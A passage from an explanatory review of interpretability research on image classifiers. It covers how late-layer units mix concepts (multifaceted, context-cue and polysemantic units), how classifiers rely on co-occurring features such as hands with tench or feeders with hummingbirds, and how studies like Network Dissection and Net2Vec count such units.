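# Mixed-concept units in the later layers of image classifiers, and what they mean for explaining decisions

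## What is a unit in an image classifier, and in what ways can it mix concepts?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled photographs. Much of the research on their inner workings uses networks trained on ImageNet, a collection whose best-known version has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "tench" (a freshwater fish) and "fireboat". A network computes its answer in stages called layers, and each layer consists of units. For each picture, a unit produces a number or a map of numbers, called its activation.

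Many units near the output of an image classifier are mixed, meaning that they respond strongly to more than one appearance, cue or concept. A concept is a property or kind of thing that a person can name and recognise. People often describe units near the output as detectors of one thing, such as dog snouts or wheels. If that were true of every unit, explaining a decision would mostly be a matter of listing the detectors that fired. When the list includes mixed units, it isn't enough to establish what was in the picture.

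### From a photograph to a class score

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, trace how a photograph of a fireboat gets its label in InceptionV1, the network that won the ImageNet classification contest in 2014. The network receives the photograph as a grid of colour values. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each layer applies the same small computation to every patch of the previous layer's output. One unit therefore produces hundreds of activations for a single photograph, one per overlapping patch. These activations, arranged by position, form the unit's activation map, which is high wherever a patch contains something the unit responds to. In such a network, "unit" normally means the whole channel, including its map. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses the word more broadly, for any scalar function of the input,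 which also includes weighted combinations of neurons, known as directions in activation space.

Early layers respond to textures and simple patterns. By the middle of the network there are patterns of activation that correspond to eyes, leaves or water, and many classes share them. For the fireboat, Carter and colleagues found three ingredients in a middle layer that raised its score: windows, a crane and water. The windows supported "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so the water had to help tell the two apart. Further on, ingredients merge. Sand and water are separate patterns in a middle layer, both supporting the class "sandbar", and in the last layer they have fused into one. (These patterns are averages over many units, so they describe what a layer as a whole represents and do not show that any single unit is mixed.)

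The last hidden layer is the penultimate layer. In InceptionV1 and many later networks, each map shrinks at this point to its average, and the photograph has become a plain list of activations. The list has 2,048 entries in ResNet-50, a later and much-studied network. One linear step then gives the class scores:

$$s_c = \sum_i w_{ci}\, a_i + b_c$$

Here $s_c$ is the score, or logit, of class $c$, $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, and $w_{ci}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to class $c$. The weights are set during training and are then the same for every picture. The constant $b_c$ is an offset for the class. Each product $w_{ci} a_i$ is one unit's contribution, which raises the score if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

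A final function, the softmax, converts scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all classes $k$. Adding 1 to $s_c$ multiplies the odds of class $c$ against any other class by $e$, about 2.7. A class's probability can also rise because the scores of other classes fell, so Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, treat the scores as the evidence for each class and prefer to study them directly.

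Researchers often write the whole network as $f = h \circ g$, where $g$ turns the picture into activations and $h$ turns activations into an answer. According to *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), they usually split the network at the penultimate layer, because later units draw on larger parts of the picture and capture more complex concepts. With the split there, $h$ is just the two formulas above, which is a large part of why this layer appeals to people who want to explain a decision.

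However, the score formula uses only the size of $a_i$. If a unit reaches 5.0 for both a cat's face and the front of a car, its contribution to any given class's score is the same in both cases, and any difference in the scores must come from other units. Usually there are many other units that can provide it. *Linking in Style* (2024) altered the 2,048 units of ResNet-50 one at a time and recorded the effect on the predicted probabilities. Some classes, such as Border Collie, were robust to every single-unit change.

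### Two ways of looking at a unit

A unit has no built-in description, so people infer one from the images that strongly activate it. The simpler method is to run a large dataset through the network, sort the images or patches by the unit's activation, and look at the first few, called the unit's top-activating images. In *Salient ImageNet* (2021), online workers judged each unit from five of these images, heat maps showing where in each image the activation was high, and versions of the same five images optimised to increase the unit's activation.

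The trouble with real photographs is that things occur together in them. If a unit's top images all contain a dog and a tennis ball, the textbook chapter *Learned Features* points out, a viewer cannot tell whether the unit responds to the dog, the ball or both. Feature visualisation avoids this by synthesising an image instead of finding one. It starts from random noise, computes for every pixel how a small change of colour would change the unit's activation (the gradient), shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, state the goal in a form that amounts to

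$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a_i(x) - R(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the image and $R$ is a penalty on images that look unnatural. For a channel, $a_i$ is the sum or average over its map. Without the penalty, the procedure tends to end in fine-grained noise that excites the unit strongly and means nothing to a person. With it, recognisable shapes appear, and they are there because they raised the activation, although how far such images can be trusted is a matter of dispute.

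Both methods ordinarily use only a unit's highest activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) groups images by how strongly they activate a unit in a late layer of ResNet-50. For one unit, the top 0.01% of images have activations between 6.37 and 7.84. Images between the top 1% and the top 10% have activations between 1.13 and 2.88, and there are 900 times as many of them. These moderate activations enter the class-score formula in the same way as the large ones.

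A unit may also respond moderately to one kind of concept and strongly to another. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divided each unit's activations into ranges and labelled each range separately. In many units, the low ranges matched general concepts such as building or sky, while the high ranges matched specific objects. The low activations also tended to lie around the object that produced the high ones, so someone who looked only at the images that activate a unit most would have reported the object and missed its surroundings.

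For dataset images, the remedy is to sample from the whole range of activations. Optimisation has no equally simple remedy, because it climbs to a single peak. *Feature Visualization* therefore optimises several images at once and penalises them for resembling one another. This produced several kinds of ball for one unit in a late layer, and cats, foxes and cars for another, unit 55 of the layer mixed4e.

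### Three kinds of mixing

The ball unit and the cat-and-car unit both respond to things that look different. Most people would still call the ball unit a sensible detector but see the cat-and-car unit as a muddle, and the usual terms reflect that judgment.

A multifaceted unit responds to different appearances of one concept. Nguyen and colleagues studied the unit for "grocery store" in a version of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network. They grouped the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class into ten clusters by their activations in the layer below. They then averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and started a separate feature visualisation from each average. The resulting images included a shop front seen from the car park, a scene with a cashier, and rows of produce in various colours. A grocery store does look like all of these, so the unit's varied responses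 are not a fault.

Cue-mixing units combine an object with things that usually accompany it. In the standard example, *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) altered photographs just enough to raise a classifier's confidence in "tench". Human fingers or faces appeared in some of the results, because a large share of the training pictures show an angler holding the fish. This is evidence about the whole class, not a single unit. *DiG-IN* (2023) tested single units in the last layer before the class scores by editing photographs to raise or lower a unit's activation. For one unit that affects the "fiddler crab" score, raising the activation brought out the sandy background and lowering it removed the sand. The crab hardly changed, but the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed dramatically. This shows that the unit responds to the sand, but leaves open whether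 it also responds to the crab. The units whose weaker activations surround their preferred object are probably closer to a true mixture of object and setting.

A polysemantic unit responds to things that people see as unrelated. The best-known case is unit 55 of layer mixed4e, which *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports is triggered by cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. The paper argues that the unit is not responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share, since feature visualisation produces separate images of eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no common element. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes another unit in the same network that seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles, "and maybe boats". The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units.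 Polysemantic units make it harder to trace how a network computes its answer. *Zoom In* notes that if a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections.

### Where one concept ends and another begins

Counting the groups of images that activate a unit has become fairly routine. Nguyen and colleagues had to set the number of clusters by hand, and called finding the true number an open problem. *DUNE* (2026) uses a clustering algorithm that determines the number for each unit. In DINOv2, a vision model trained without class labels, some units have one cluster and others as many as eight. But the count alone does not distinguish a multifaceted unit from a polysemantic one, because somebody still has to decide whether the clusters belong together.

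*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models, calls a unit faceted if the things it responds to share a meaning, as knives, forks and spoons do, and polysemantic if they don't, as with dice and poetry. The paper acknowledges that this definition is subjective for now, because nobody has specified what sharing a meaning amounts to. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) had the same difficulty in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, which studies a model that answers questions about pictures. They count a unit that responds to airplanes and airports as having one meaning, while admitting that the two could equally be separate concepts or a single one, aviation. They count a unit for doughnuts and carrots as polysemantic. Yet "food" covers doughnuts and carrots about as well as "aviation" covers airplanes and airports, so the classification seems to depend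 on which general word came to mind.

It is sometimes unclear whether a unit mixes concepts. The 15 top images for one hidden unit in Nguyen and colleagues' network included turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. The unit might respond to four separate concepts, or it might detect a single one, "something underwater", that is useful for many classes. The researchers applied two further visualisation methods to units like this and still could not tell which explanation was right.

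Things can also look alike without being related in meaning. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit that responds to dog fur and also to a certain spoon whose texture and colour resemble fur. The unit is consistent as a texture detector, even though dog fur and the spoon are unrelated in meaning. Carter and colleagues report a similar overlap, in a pattern across units, between the red stitching on a baseball and the teeth and pink mouth of a shark. Calling a unit "polysemantic" is therefore a judgement that depends on human categories and the chosen level of description. This judgement is easy to make for cats and cars but close to arbitrary for doughnuts and carrots.

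### A mixed unit and a puzzled observer

Whether a unit responds to several things is a property of the network, while whether a person can tell what it responds to depends on the person and the images they are shown. A unit can therefore respond to several things without being hard to interpret, and vice versa.

Unit 55 of mixed4e is thoroughly mixed but easy to interpret, because people who see enough of the images it responds to will list both cats and cars. Some units in the early layers of InceptionV1 were harder to interpret even though they respond to a single pattern, fine detail on one side of a patch and smoothness on the other. This pattern is a useful sign of an object's edge against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues found these units confusing at first because they had no ready word for what the units did, but later thought them simple and elegant.

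The same unit can receive different descriptions depending on the method used. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o, a commercial AI model, describe units from the images that activated them most. Given five plain photographs for one unit, it described indoor settings or rooms. Given the same photographs with the active regions marked, it described lamps. Automatic labelling methods also disagree. One ResNet-50 unit in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* received the label "lobster" from one method and "human hands" from another, while the paper's own weighted description combined crustaceans with wind instruments. The unit may mix lobsters with hands, since hands hold both lobsters and instruments such as clarinets, or one of the methods may be wrong. The disagreement alone does not show which explanation is correct.

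The same caution applies to units that no label fits. *Learned Features* reports a test that compared each unit's activation maps with outlines people had drawn of more than 1,000 concepts. In a late layer of VGG, another ImageNet network, 193 of the 512 channels matched none of the concepts. Some of the 193 may well be polysemantic, but others may respond to a single concept that was missing from the list.

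### Hidden units and class units

The activation of a class's output unit is the class score $s_c$. Training raises this score on images with that class's label and lowers it on the rest, so the label provides a standard for judging what the unit responds to. A hidden unit has no label, and training shapes it only through its usefulness to the class scores. It can therefore come to respond to both cats and cars if that improves the scores.

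The literature does not always distinguish the two, and the "grocery store neuron" is in fact an output unit. In Nguyen and colleagues' examples, output units show different facets of a single concept, while units in the two hidden layers directly below seem to blend different objects, as in the underwater case. They picked those examples by hand to show variety, so the contrast is suggestive but does not show how common blending is.

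An output unit can also mix concepts, even though it has a class label. The network classified some of the images synthesised to excite the "grocery store" unit as custard apples or figs first and grocery stores second. The facets of the "fishing reel" unit include close-ups of reels, reels lying beside fish, and people fishing at sea. When Nguyen and colleagues started from a photograph with a fish in it and optimised the image to increase the "fishing reel" unit's activation, the procedure added more fish and no reels.

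## What does a classifier respond to when it recognises an umbrella or a bee?

The extra fish in the "fishing reel" images suggest that the name of a class can be a poor guide to what raises its score. Researchers can test what raises the score fairly directly by showing the network the object without the things that usually appear with it, or those things without the object. There is little direct evidence for umbrellas and bees, only one informal test and a couple of photographs. Researchers have studied classes such as tench and hummingbird more closely, and those studies give a much better idea of how the things around an object affect its score.

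### Umbrellas made of leaves

Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, used umbrellas to examine whether AI systems understand words the way people do. Frogs and monkeys occasionally hold a leaf or a flower over themselves in the rain, and people who see a photograph of this easily recognise the umbrella. Lake and Murphy gave such photographs to a ResNet-50 that had correctly identified every umbrella in a set of ordinary pictures. It didn't choose "umbrella" for any of the animal photographs. Among the 1,000 labels, "umbrella" had a median rank of 181 and a best rank of 42. "Hook", "stove" and "volcano" were among the labels that ranked higher.

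Lake and Murphy anticipate the objection that a person might not call these things umbrellas either. They answer that the network did not have to produce the word, only compare it with the other words in its vocabulary, and that "umbrella" fits the scenes better than "volcano" does. That seems right but incomplete, because the network learned the label from photographs, presumably of manufactured umbrellas, and nothing in that training rewards it for detecting that a leaf keeps the rain off.

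So the test shows that rain and an animal sheltering under something are not enough to produce the label, but it can't show which visible cues are enough. The improvised umbrellas differ from ordinary ones in several ways: there is a leaf in place of the fabric and ribs, a frog in place of a person, and often no street or beach. Any of these changes could have lowered "umbrella" from its usual rank. A label placed at random would have a median rank of about 500, so something in the pictures may have raised the score for "umbrella" slightly, but the rank doesn't show what. Testing whether people or rain contribute to the score would require photographs of people in the rain with no umbrella, and of open umbrellas with nobody under them.

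### Bees on a bird feeder

The evidence on bees comes from an example about hummingbirds. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet classifiers for features that often appear with a class and trigger its label by themselves. One of their main examples is the hummingbird feeder. All four classifiers they tried gave the label "hummingbird" to photographs of a feeder with no bird. Two of these photographs showed bees sitting on the feeder, and all four classifiers still labelled them "hummingbird", even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

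Neuhaus and colleagues attribute this partly to flowers. Hummingbird feeders have parts that imitate flowers, and flowers appear with both bees and hummingbirds in the training photographs. Flowers can also produce the label "hummingbird" without a feeder, since many of the birdless photographs their search found just showed red flowers. Flowers may raise the "bee" score too, but the two photographs can't establish whether they do, or how much the bee's striped body contributes. They show only that the classifier can favour another class over "bee" when a bee is visible alongside something strongly associated with that other class.

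### Tench without water, lionfish without fins

Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) come closer to an inventory of cues for tench. Their tool, *SUMMIT*, summarises which channels of InceptionV1 are active across all the training photographs of a class. For each photograph, it takes the highest value in each channel's activation map and records the few channels with the largest values. It then counts how often each channel is recorded. It does a similar count for the connections between layers, recording which five channels in the previous layer fed each channel most strongly. A graph algorithm, Personalized PageRank, combines the two counts and picks out the channels that matter most for the class.

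In the early layers, the graph for "tench" had many channels for fingers, hands and people but none for fish or water. Channels for fish and scales first appeared in a middle layer, mixed4d. They responded to the body of the fish, and there was no channel for an eye, a face or a fin. One intermediate channel responded to hands holding fish, and its inputs included channels for scales, people and fish. Hohman and colleagues then checked the training photographs and found that most show a person holding the fish.

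They then looked at lionfish, which people do not normally hold because their spines are venomous. As expected, the graph for "lionfish" had no people channels. It also had few channels for parts of a fish. Most channels responded to textures such as stripes and quills, and a channel for an orange fish in water drew on these only in the final layers. The classifier therefore recognises a lionfish by part of the animal's own appearance, unlike the fingers, which belong to the person holding the fish.

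The graph ends at the last convolutional layer, before the weights $w_{ci}$ turn activations into class scores, so it doesn't show how much each channel contributes to a score. If hands fill the tench photographs, hand channels will be highly active and will appear in the graph even if their weight to "tench" is zero. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* uses edited photographs to link image content to the tench score, though with another classifier.

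### Classes narrower or broader than their names

The opposite test, in which the object is present but the things that usually appear with it are missing, comes from Gkartzonika, Gkalelis and Mezaris (2022), in *Learning visual explanations for DCNN-based image classifiers using an attention mechanism*. They trained a small add-on to a VGG-16 classifier to produce a heat map for a chosen class. During training, the add-on masks each photograph with its heat map and learns to keep the highlighted area small without changing the classifier's answer. They then used the heat maps to work out why the classifier misclassified certain test photographs.

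For "sunglasses", the maps covered the glasses and the face around them. When the face was hidden or absent, the classifier gave labels such as "shoe shop" and "loudspeaker". It recognised full soup bowls but labelled empty ones "tray" or "face powder", and the training photographs mostly showed full bowls. For "rugby ball", the maps covered the field and the players, and the classifier did not recognise balls shown without them. Gkartzonika and colleagues conclude that it had learned "human face wearing sunglasses", "soup bowl filled with food" and "rugby game". The first two concepts are narrower than their class names, and the third is broader.

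The researchers picked these few examples and give no count of how often the classifier fails on empty bowls. A ball photographed alone may also differ from the usual picture in size and lighting. The soup bowl is perhaps the most convincing of the three examples, because for that one the researchers report checking the training photographs as well as the errors.

### The facets of a class unit

The method behind the "grocery store" images, multifaceted feature visualisation, can show what varieties of picture any class unit accepts. In full, the procedure of Nguyen and colleagues runs as follows:

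1. Run all the training photographs of the class through the network and record the 4,096 activations of each one in the penultimate layer.
2. Compress each list of 4,096 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the photographs differ most.
3. Place the photographs on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method that puts items with similar lists close together.
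4. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means, which assigns each photograph to the nearest of ten centres and moves the centres until they settle.
5. Average, pixel by pixel, the 15 photographs nearest each centre. The researchers also tried 1, 50, 100 and 200 photographs, and 15 worked best.
6. Start a feature visualisation from each average.

The result is up to ten synthetic images for one unit. For "bell pepper", they include a single red pepper on white, a group of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant or on a cutting board. These images differ mostly in the peppers themselves, so the unit is multifaceted in the ordinary sense. The "bow tie" images show a tie on a white background, one person wearing a tie, two people wearing ties, and cats wearing ties, so the facets include the wearer. The "fishing reel" unit looks more like a cue-mixing unit, because its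 images show fish and anglers as well as reels against ocean blue and forest green.

The starting image already contains a blurred version of the facet, so it may shape the result as well as the unit does. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by starting from single photographs and from blends of two. A blend of two facets usually turned into one or the other and seldom into a hybrid. Photographs of stuffed or cut-open peppers turned into whole peppers, so the starting image does not fully determine the result. They suggest that the network may never have learned to associate stuffing with the class, or that whole peppers are so common in training that the optimisation drifts towards them. However, the facet does keep the general colour layout of the averaged starting image. A blue background in a "fishing reel" facet may therefore come from the starting image as much as from the unit. The added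 fish are better evidence of what the unit responds to, since they were not in the starting image.

### Why training rewards companions

An ImageNet photograph usually shows several things but has only one label. Gkartzonika and colleagues found pictures with both a screw and a screwdriver, a warplane and an aircraft carrier, or a pier and a boathouse, where only one answer counts as correct. During training, the network receives the whole picture and its label, with no indication of which part the label refers to.

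The arithmetic of training makes the consequence fairly plain. After each photograph, the standard procedure changes the weight from unit $i$ to class $c$ by

$$\Delta w_{ci} = \eta\,(y_c - p_c)\,a_i$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size, $p_c$ is the probability the network gave to class $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other. Take a unit that responds to hands. On a tench photograph with hands in it, $a_i$ is large and $y_c - p_c$ is positive, so the unit's weight to "tench" grows. On photographs of other classes with hands in them the weight shrinks, in proportion to the probability that the network wrongly gave to "tench". Nothing in the formula distinguishes the fish from the fingers. If hands help to predict the label beyond what the other units already predict, their weight ends up positive. (A class score can therefore mix cues even if every hidden unit responds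 to one thing, with one unit for hands and another for scales.)

A classifier can learn to associate an object with a class even if most photographs of that class don't include the object. Neuhaus and colleagues found a feeder in about 15% of the "hummingbird" training photographs and part of one in another 15%. Feeders appear in no other class. "Hummingbird" is therefore the right answer whenever a feeder appears in training, and no photograph reduces the weight the network gives to feeders.

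Classifiers use backgrounds in the same way. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* includes maps of the activation patterns that InceptionV1 most often uses for a single class. The map for "red fox" shows pointed ears and white snouts, along with woods and snow. The map for "ibex" shows horns and brown fur, along with rocky hillsides. The map for "great white shark" includes a baseball pattern because of a visual resemblance, rather than because baseballs and sharks appear together. Such a pattern can affect the classifier's answer just as much as a background can. Pasting a baseball into a picture of a grey whale changed the label to "great white shark".

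### When a companion helps and when it misleads

People use context too, and a network is not making a mistake when it responds to rocky hillsides. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore distinguish three cases. A feature is correlated with a class if it often appears with the object but can also appear without it. It becomes spurious when the classifier learns it as a feature of the class. It is harmful if it alone is enough for the classifier to assign the label when the object is absent.

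A classifier can give the correct label even when the labelled object is missing from the image. Networks normally receive a cropped version of each test photograph, and in the "balance beam" and "puck" classes the crop often leaves the object out. The classifier can then reach the correct answer only from what remains in view, such as the gymnast or the ice rink. When Neuhaus and colleagues removed the contributions of the companions they had identified from one classifier, its accuracy on the ordinary test set fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Several of the new errors were on images without the labelled object, which the classifier had previously got right from other things in view.

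A classifier can make two kinds of error when it relies on things that often appear alongside an object. The first is to apply the object's label to pictures that don't show the object, such as "freight car" for graffiti or "koala" for eucalyptus leaves. Accuracy on the test set can stay high, because freight cars with graffiti still get the correct label and the test set may contain no graffiti on its own, so the problem is likely to surface only when somebody uses the classifier on other pictures. The second kind occurs when the same thing appears alongside two classes, and the classifier favours the class where it is more common. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often in the "fireboat" photographs, so the classifier labels many fountains with a jet "fireboat". This error is easier to notice because it lowers test accuracy.

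The definition of "harmful" leaves out cases like the empty soup bowl, where the object is in full view but the network misses it because the things that usually appear with it are absent. For someone relying on the classifier, that is as much of an error as detecting a hummingbird that isn't there.

### How many classes have such companions?

The first large counts were of single units. *Salient ImageNet* took the five most important units in the penultimate layer for each of 232 ImageNet classes and asked online workers whether each unit showed the main object, a separate object or the background. A unit's importance is its average activation on images of the class multiplied by the weight connecting it to the class score (*Spuriosity Rankings*, 2022). Workers judged that 160 of the 1,160 class-unit pairs, about 14%, showed a separate object or the background.

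Judging units one at a time has a drawback in a layer where a unit can respond to several concepts. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that a ResNet-50 has only about two units per class in this layer, and that this kind of audit counts some units as showing the main object for one class and a companion object for another, even though the images look quite different. The top five units of a class also tend to pick out similar photographs, and for "hummingbird" they missed the feeder.

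Their own audit uses combinations of units. For each training photograph of a class, they list the contributions $w_{ci} a_i$ and apply PCA to the lists, which finds the combinations that vary most within the class. The class score then splits into a sum over these combinations,

$$s_c(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l(x) + \text{constant}$$

where $\alpha_l(x)$ is the amount that combination $l$ adds for photograph $x$. They synthesised an image for each of the top 128 combinations, starting from plain grey, and kept the ten whose images gave the highest confidence in the class. A researcher then inspected these ten, together with real photographs and heat maps, at about 45 seconds per class. After a second person had checked the results, 322 companion features in 233 classes remained. This is likely to be an undercount, since the criteria were strict and the inspection covered only ten combinations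 per class.

Next they collected real photographs that show a companion without the object, 75 for each of 100 classes. A classifier should give these a lower probability for the class than it gives to real examples. The AUC measures the chance that a randomly chosen real example gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen photograph without the object. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, averaged 0.803 when trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet. It averaged 0.910 when it was trained first on a version with about 21,000 classes, some of which are themselves companions, such as bird feeders and flags. The most accurate model in their main comparison, with 89.8% on ordinary ImageNet, scored 0.919. So more varied labels help, but "flagpole" and "bookshop" remained badly affected. The photographs without the object were deliberately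 hard, because each qualified only if at least two of four classifiers had already got it wrong. The AUCs are therefore useful for comparing models but do not give the error rate on everyday photographs.

### Do newer models still do this?

In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) used a classifier's weights to find what it responds to besides the object itself. They worked with CLIP, a network that places pictures and phrases in the same space of activations. They started each class's weights at the position of the class name, trained them on ImageNet, and checked which phrases unrelated to any class the weights had moved towards. For "fire truck", one such phrase was "firemen". To test its effect, they used an image generator to make 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen, and checked the pictures by hand. The classifier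 recognised every peafowl in the first set. In the second, it recognised 5.3% and labelled 93.4% "fire truck", although the pictures contained no truck.

Two other companions gave less clear results. Shrimp and pasta next to a Bernese mountain dog cut correct answers from 99.8% to 10.6%, but the classifier labelled only 37.2% of the pictures "American lobster", the class predicted from the weights. About half got other wrong labels, so the general clutter of a meal may have caused much of the drop. The researchers also tested many other ImageNet classifiers on the pictures. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of them, all of which recognised the peafowl every time when it was alone.

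| Classifier | Peafowl with firemen | Bernese mountain dog alone | Bernese mountain dog with shrimp and pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4.6 | 96.2 | 23.3 |
| ResNet-50, first published weights | 30.1 | 73.9 | 54.5 |
| ResNet-50, second published weights | 80.1 | 99.7 | 88.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 55.9 | 95.3 | 76.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 83.5 | 99.3 | 78.0 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 98.3 | 99.2 | 88.1 |

Păduraru and colleagues emphasise that even large models fail, and some clearly do, but the variation between models is just as striking. The two ResNet-50 rows are for the same architecture with different weights, so the difference between 30.1% and 80.1% must come from training. EfficientNetV2-S hardly reacts to the firemen but still loses 11 points to the shrimp. Because a model can be nearly free of one companion cue and keep another, it is hard to tell from a few examples whether the problem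 is solved. None of the architectures compared is newer than 2022.

A more recent audit, *Corner Cases* (2025), removed the object from ImageNet photographs, filled the gap with plausible background and tested a ConvNeXt-Base on the edited images. High accuracy on a class then means that the surroundings are enough to predict it. The researchers used the results to find the classes with the most predictive backgrounds and those that depend most on the object itself. The ten classes they chose from the object-dependent end are nine dog breeds and the box turtle. This fits the account of training above fairly well, because ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds, and a living-room background does little to distinguish a Maltese from a Shih-Tzu if both are photographed in living rooms.

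## How common are mixed units in the later layers, and do they become rarer with depth?

Estimates of how many units are mixed, or polysemantic, vary widely. In the last convolutional layer of a small scene classifier, one team looked only at the highest activations and judged 31% of a sample of units polysemantic. Another team included weaker activations and judged about 85% polysemantic. It is less clear whether mixing becomes rarer with depth. Units in later layers are easier to name than those in early layers, but they don't necessarily respond to fewer things.

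### Matching units to a list of concepts

The best-known way to label units in bulk comes from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. It is the test in which 193 of 512 VGG channels matched no concept. It uses Broden, a collection of photographs with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept. For each unit, the method works as follows:

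1. Run all the photographs through the network and find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of each photograph and mark the region above the threshold.
3. Compare this region with the region labelled for each concept.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU}_{i,q} = \frac{\sum_x |M_i(x) \cap L_q(x)|}{\sum_x |M_i(x) \cup L_q(x)|}$$

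Here $M_i(x)$ is the region of photograph $x$ where unit $i$ is above its threshold, and $L_q(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $q$. The numerator is the number of pixels in both regions, and the denominator is the number in at least one. The IoU is 1 when the regions are identical and 0 when they do not overlap. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector of a concept if its IoU with that concept is above 0.04.

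An IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. If the two regions have the same total area, an IoU of 0.04 means that only about 8% of the unit's region lies on the concept, and the rest could lie on anything. But a low IoU doesn't prove that a unit is mixed, because a unit's region covers so little of the dataset. A unit that was active only on sky would still score poorly for "sky" if it missed most of the sky.

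The method also isn't designed to find mixed units. Bau and colleagues note that one unit may pass the threshold for several concepts, but they label it only with the highest-scoring concept. They would count the cat-and-car unit as either a cat detector or a car detector.

They had online workers check the labels of units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. For each unit, workers saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. The check covered only units with a human-written description from an earlier study that workers had agreed with. The table gives the results for the network's five convolutional layers.

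| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with an agreed human description | 59% | 49% | 64% | 67% | 76% |
| Of these, human description accepted by a second group | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Of these, Network Dissection label accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

Much of the rise from 37% to 71% probably comes from the list of concepts rather than from units becoming cleaner with depth. Bau and colleagues attribute the low figure at conv1 to Broden's lack of suitable words for simple colours and textures. When people wrote the descriptions themselves, acceptance rose only from 82% to 91%. The 71% also covers only 194 of the 256 units in conv5, so workers accepted labels for about 54% of the whole layer.

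The question is also worded so that a phrase only has to describe most of the patches, which means a unit with nine dog patches and six car patches could pass as a dog detector. The check can show that a label usually fits, but not what the unit does the rest of the time.

### How many units does one concept need?

Bau and colleagues found that single units match concepts much better than random combinations of units do. Using an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) showed in *Net2Vec* that combinations chosen for a particular concept match it better than single units do. They started from the argument that a layer has a few hundred channels, while the network may need to represent many more concepts, so it must represent at least some of them with several channels at once.

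To test this, they took 682 Broden concepts with marked regions and found the unit with the highest IoU for each. They then trained a weighted combination of all the units in the layer to mark the same regions:

$$M(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i v_i\, \mathbb{1}[A_i(x) > T_i]\Big)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 at positions where unit $i$'s activation map $A_i$ exceeds its threshold $T_i$, and 0 elsewhere. The weights $v_i$ are learned separately for each concept. The function $\sigma$ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and the combination marks positions where that number exceeds one half. Fong and Vedaldi also trained a simpler version that only predicts whether a photograph contains the concept.

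On average, combinations of units outperformed the best single unit in every layer, by up to four times for some colours. In conv5, combinations were best at marking a concept's region when they used 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. When the task was to decide whether a concept was present, performance stopped improving by 50 units for most categories and was near its best with about 15 for scenes.

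A typical concept draws on many units, but that doesn't quite show that each of those units serves many concepts. Fong and Vedaldi tested this separately by counting how many concepts each unit was the best match for. In conv1, about 15% of units were the best match for at least 20 of the 682 concepts. But every concept has a best unit, however poor the match, so the average must be 10.7 concepts per unit in conv1, which has 64 units, and 2.7 in conv5, which has 256. Because the average falls simply from having more units, these counts can't show whether sharing becomes rarer with depth.

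A unit that several classes share is also not necessarily polysemantic. One conv5 unit was involved in recognising sheep, horses and cows, and its activation maps covered the animals' torsos, so "torso of a farm animal" describes it well.

Fong and Vedaldi's data show no clear trend towards one unit per concept in later layers. For deciding whether a concept was present, the combination of units did at least as well as the best single unit for 87.8% of concepts in conv1 and 88.1% in conv5. For marking the concept's region, the share fell from 91.6% to 75.7%, which might suggest that single units become more sufficient with depth. But when Fong and Vedaldi examined the concepts for which the combination did worse, they found that most had few training examples or were very small objects, which are hard to mark on the coarse maps of a late layer.

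They also warn against judging a unit by its best examples. In many photographs of dogs and trains, the best single unit for the concept never exceeded its threshold where the dog or train appeared. The unit's top-activating images looked convincing because they did not include those photographs.

### Describing a unit with a formula

Labelling a unit with a single concept can miss other concepts it responds to, so *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes units with logical formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The paper studies the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes.

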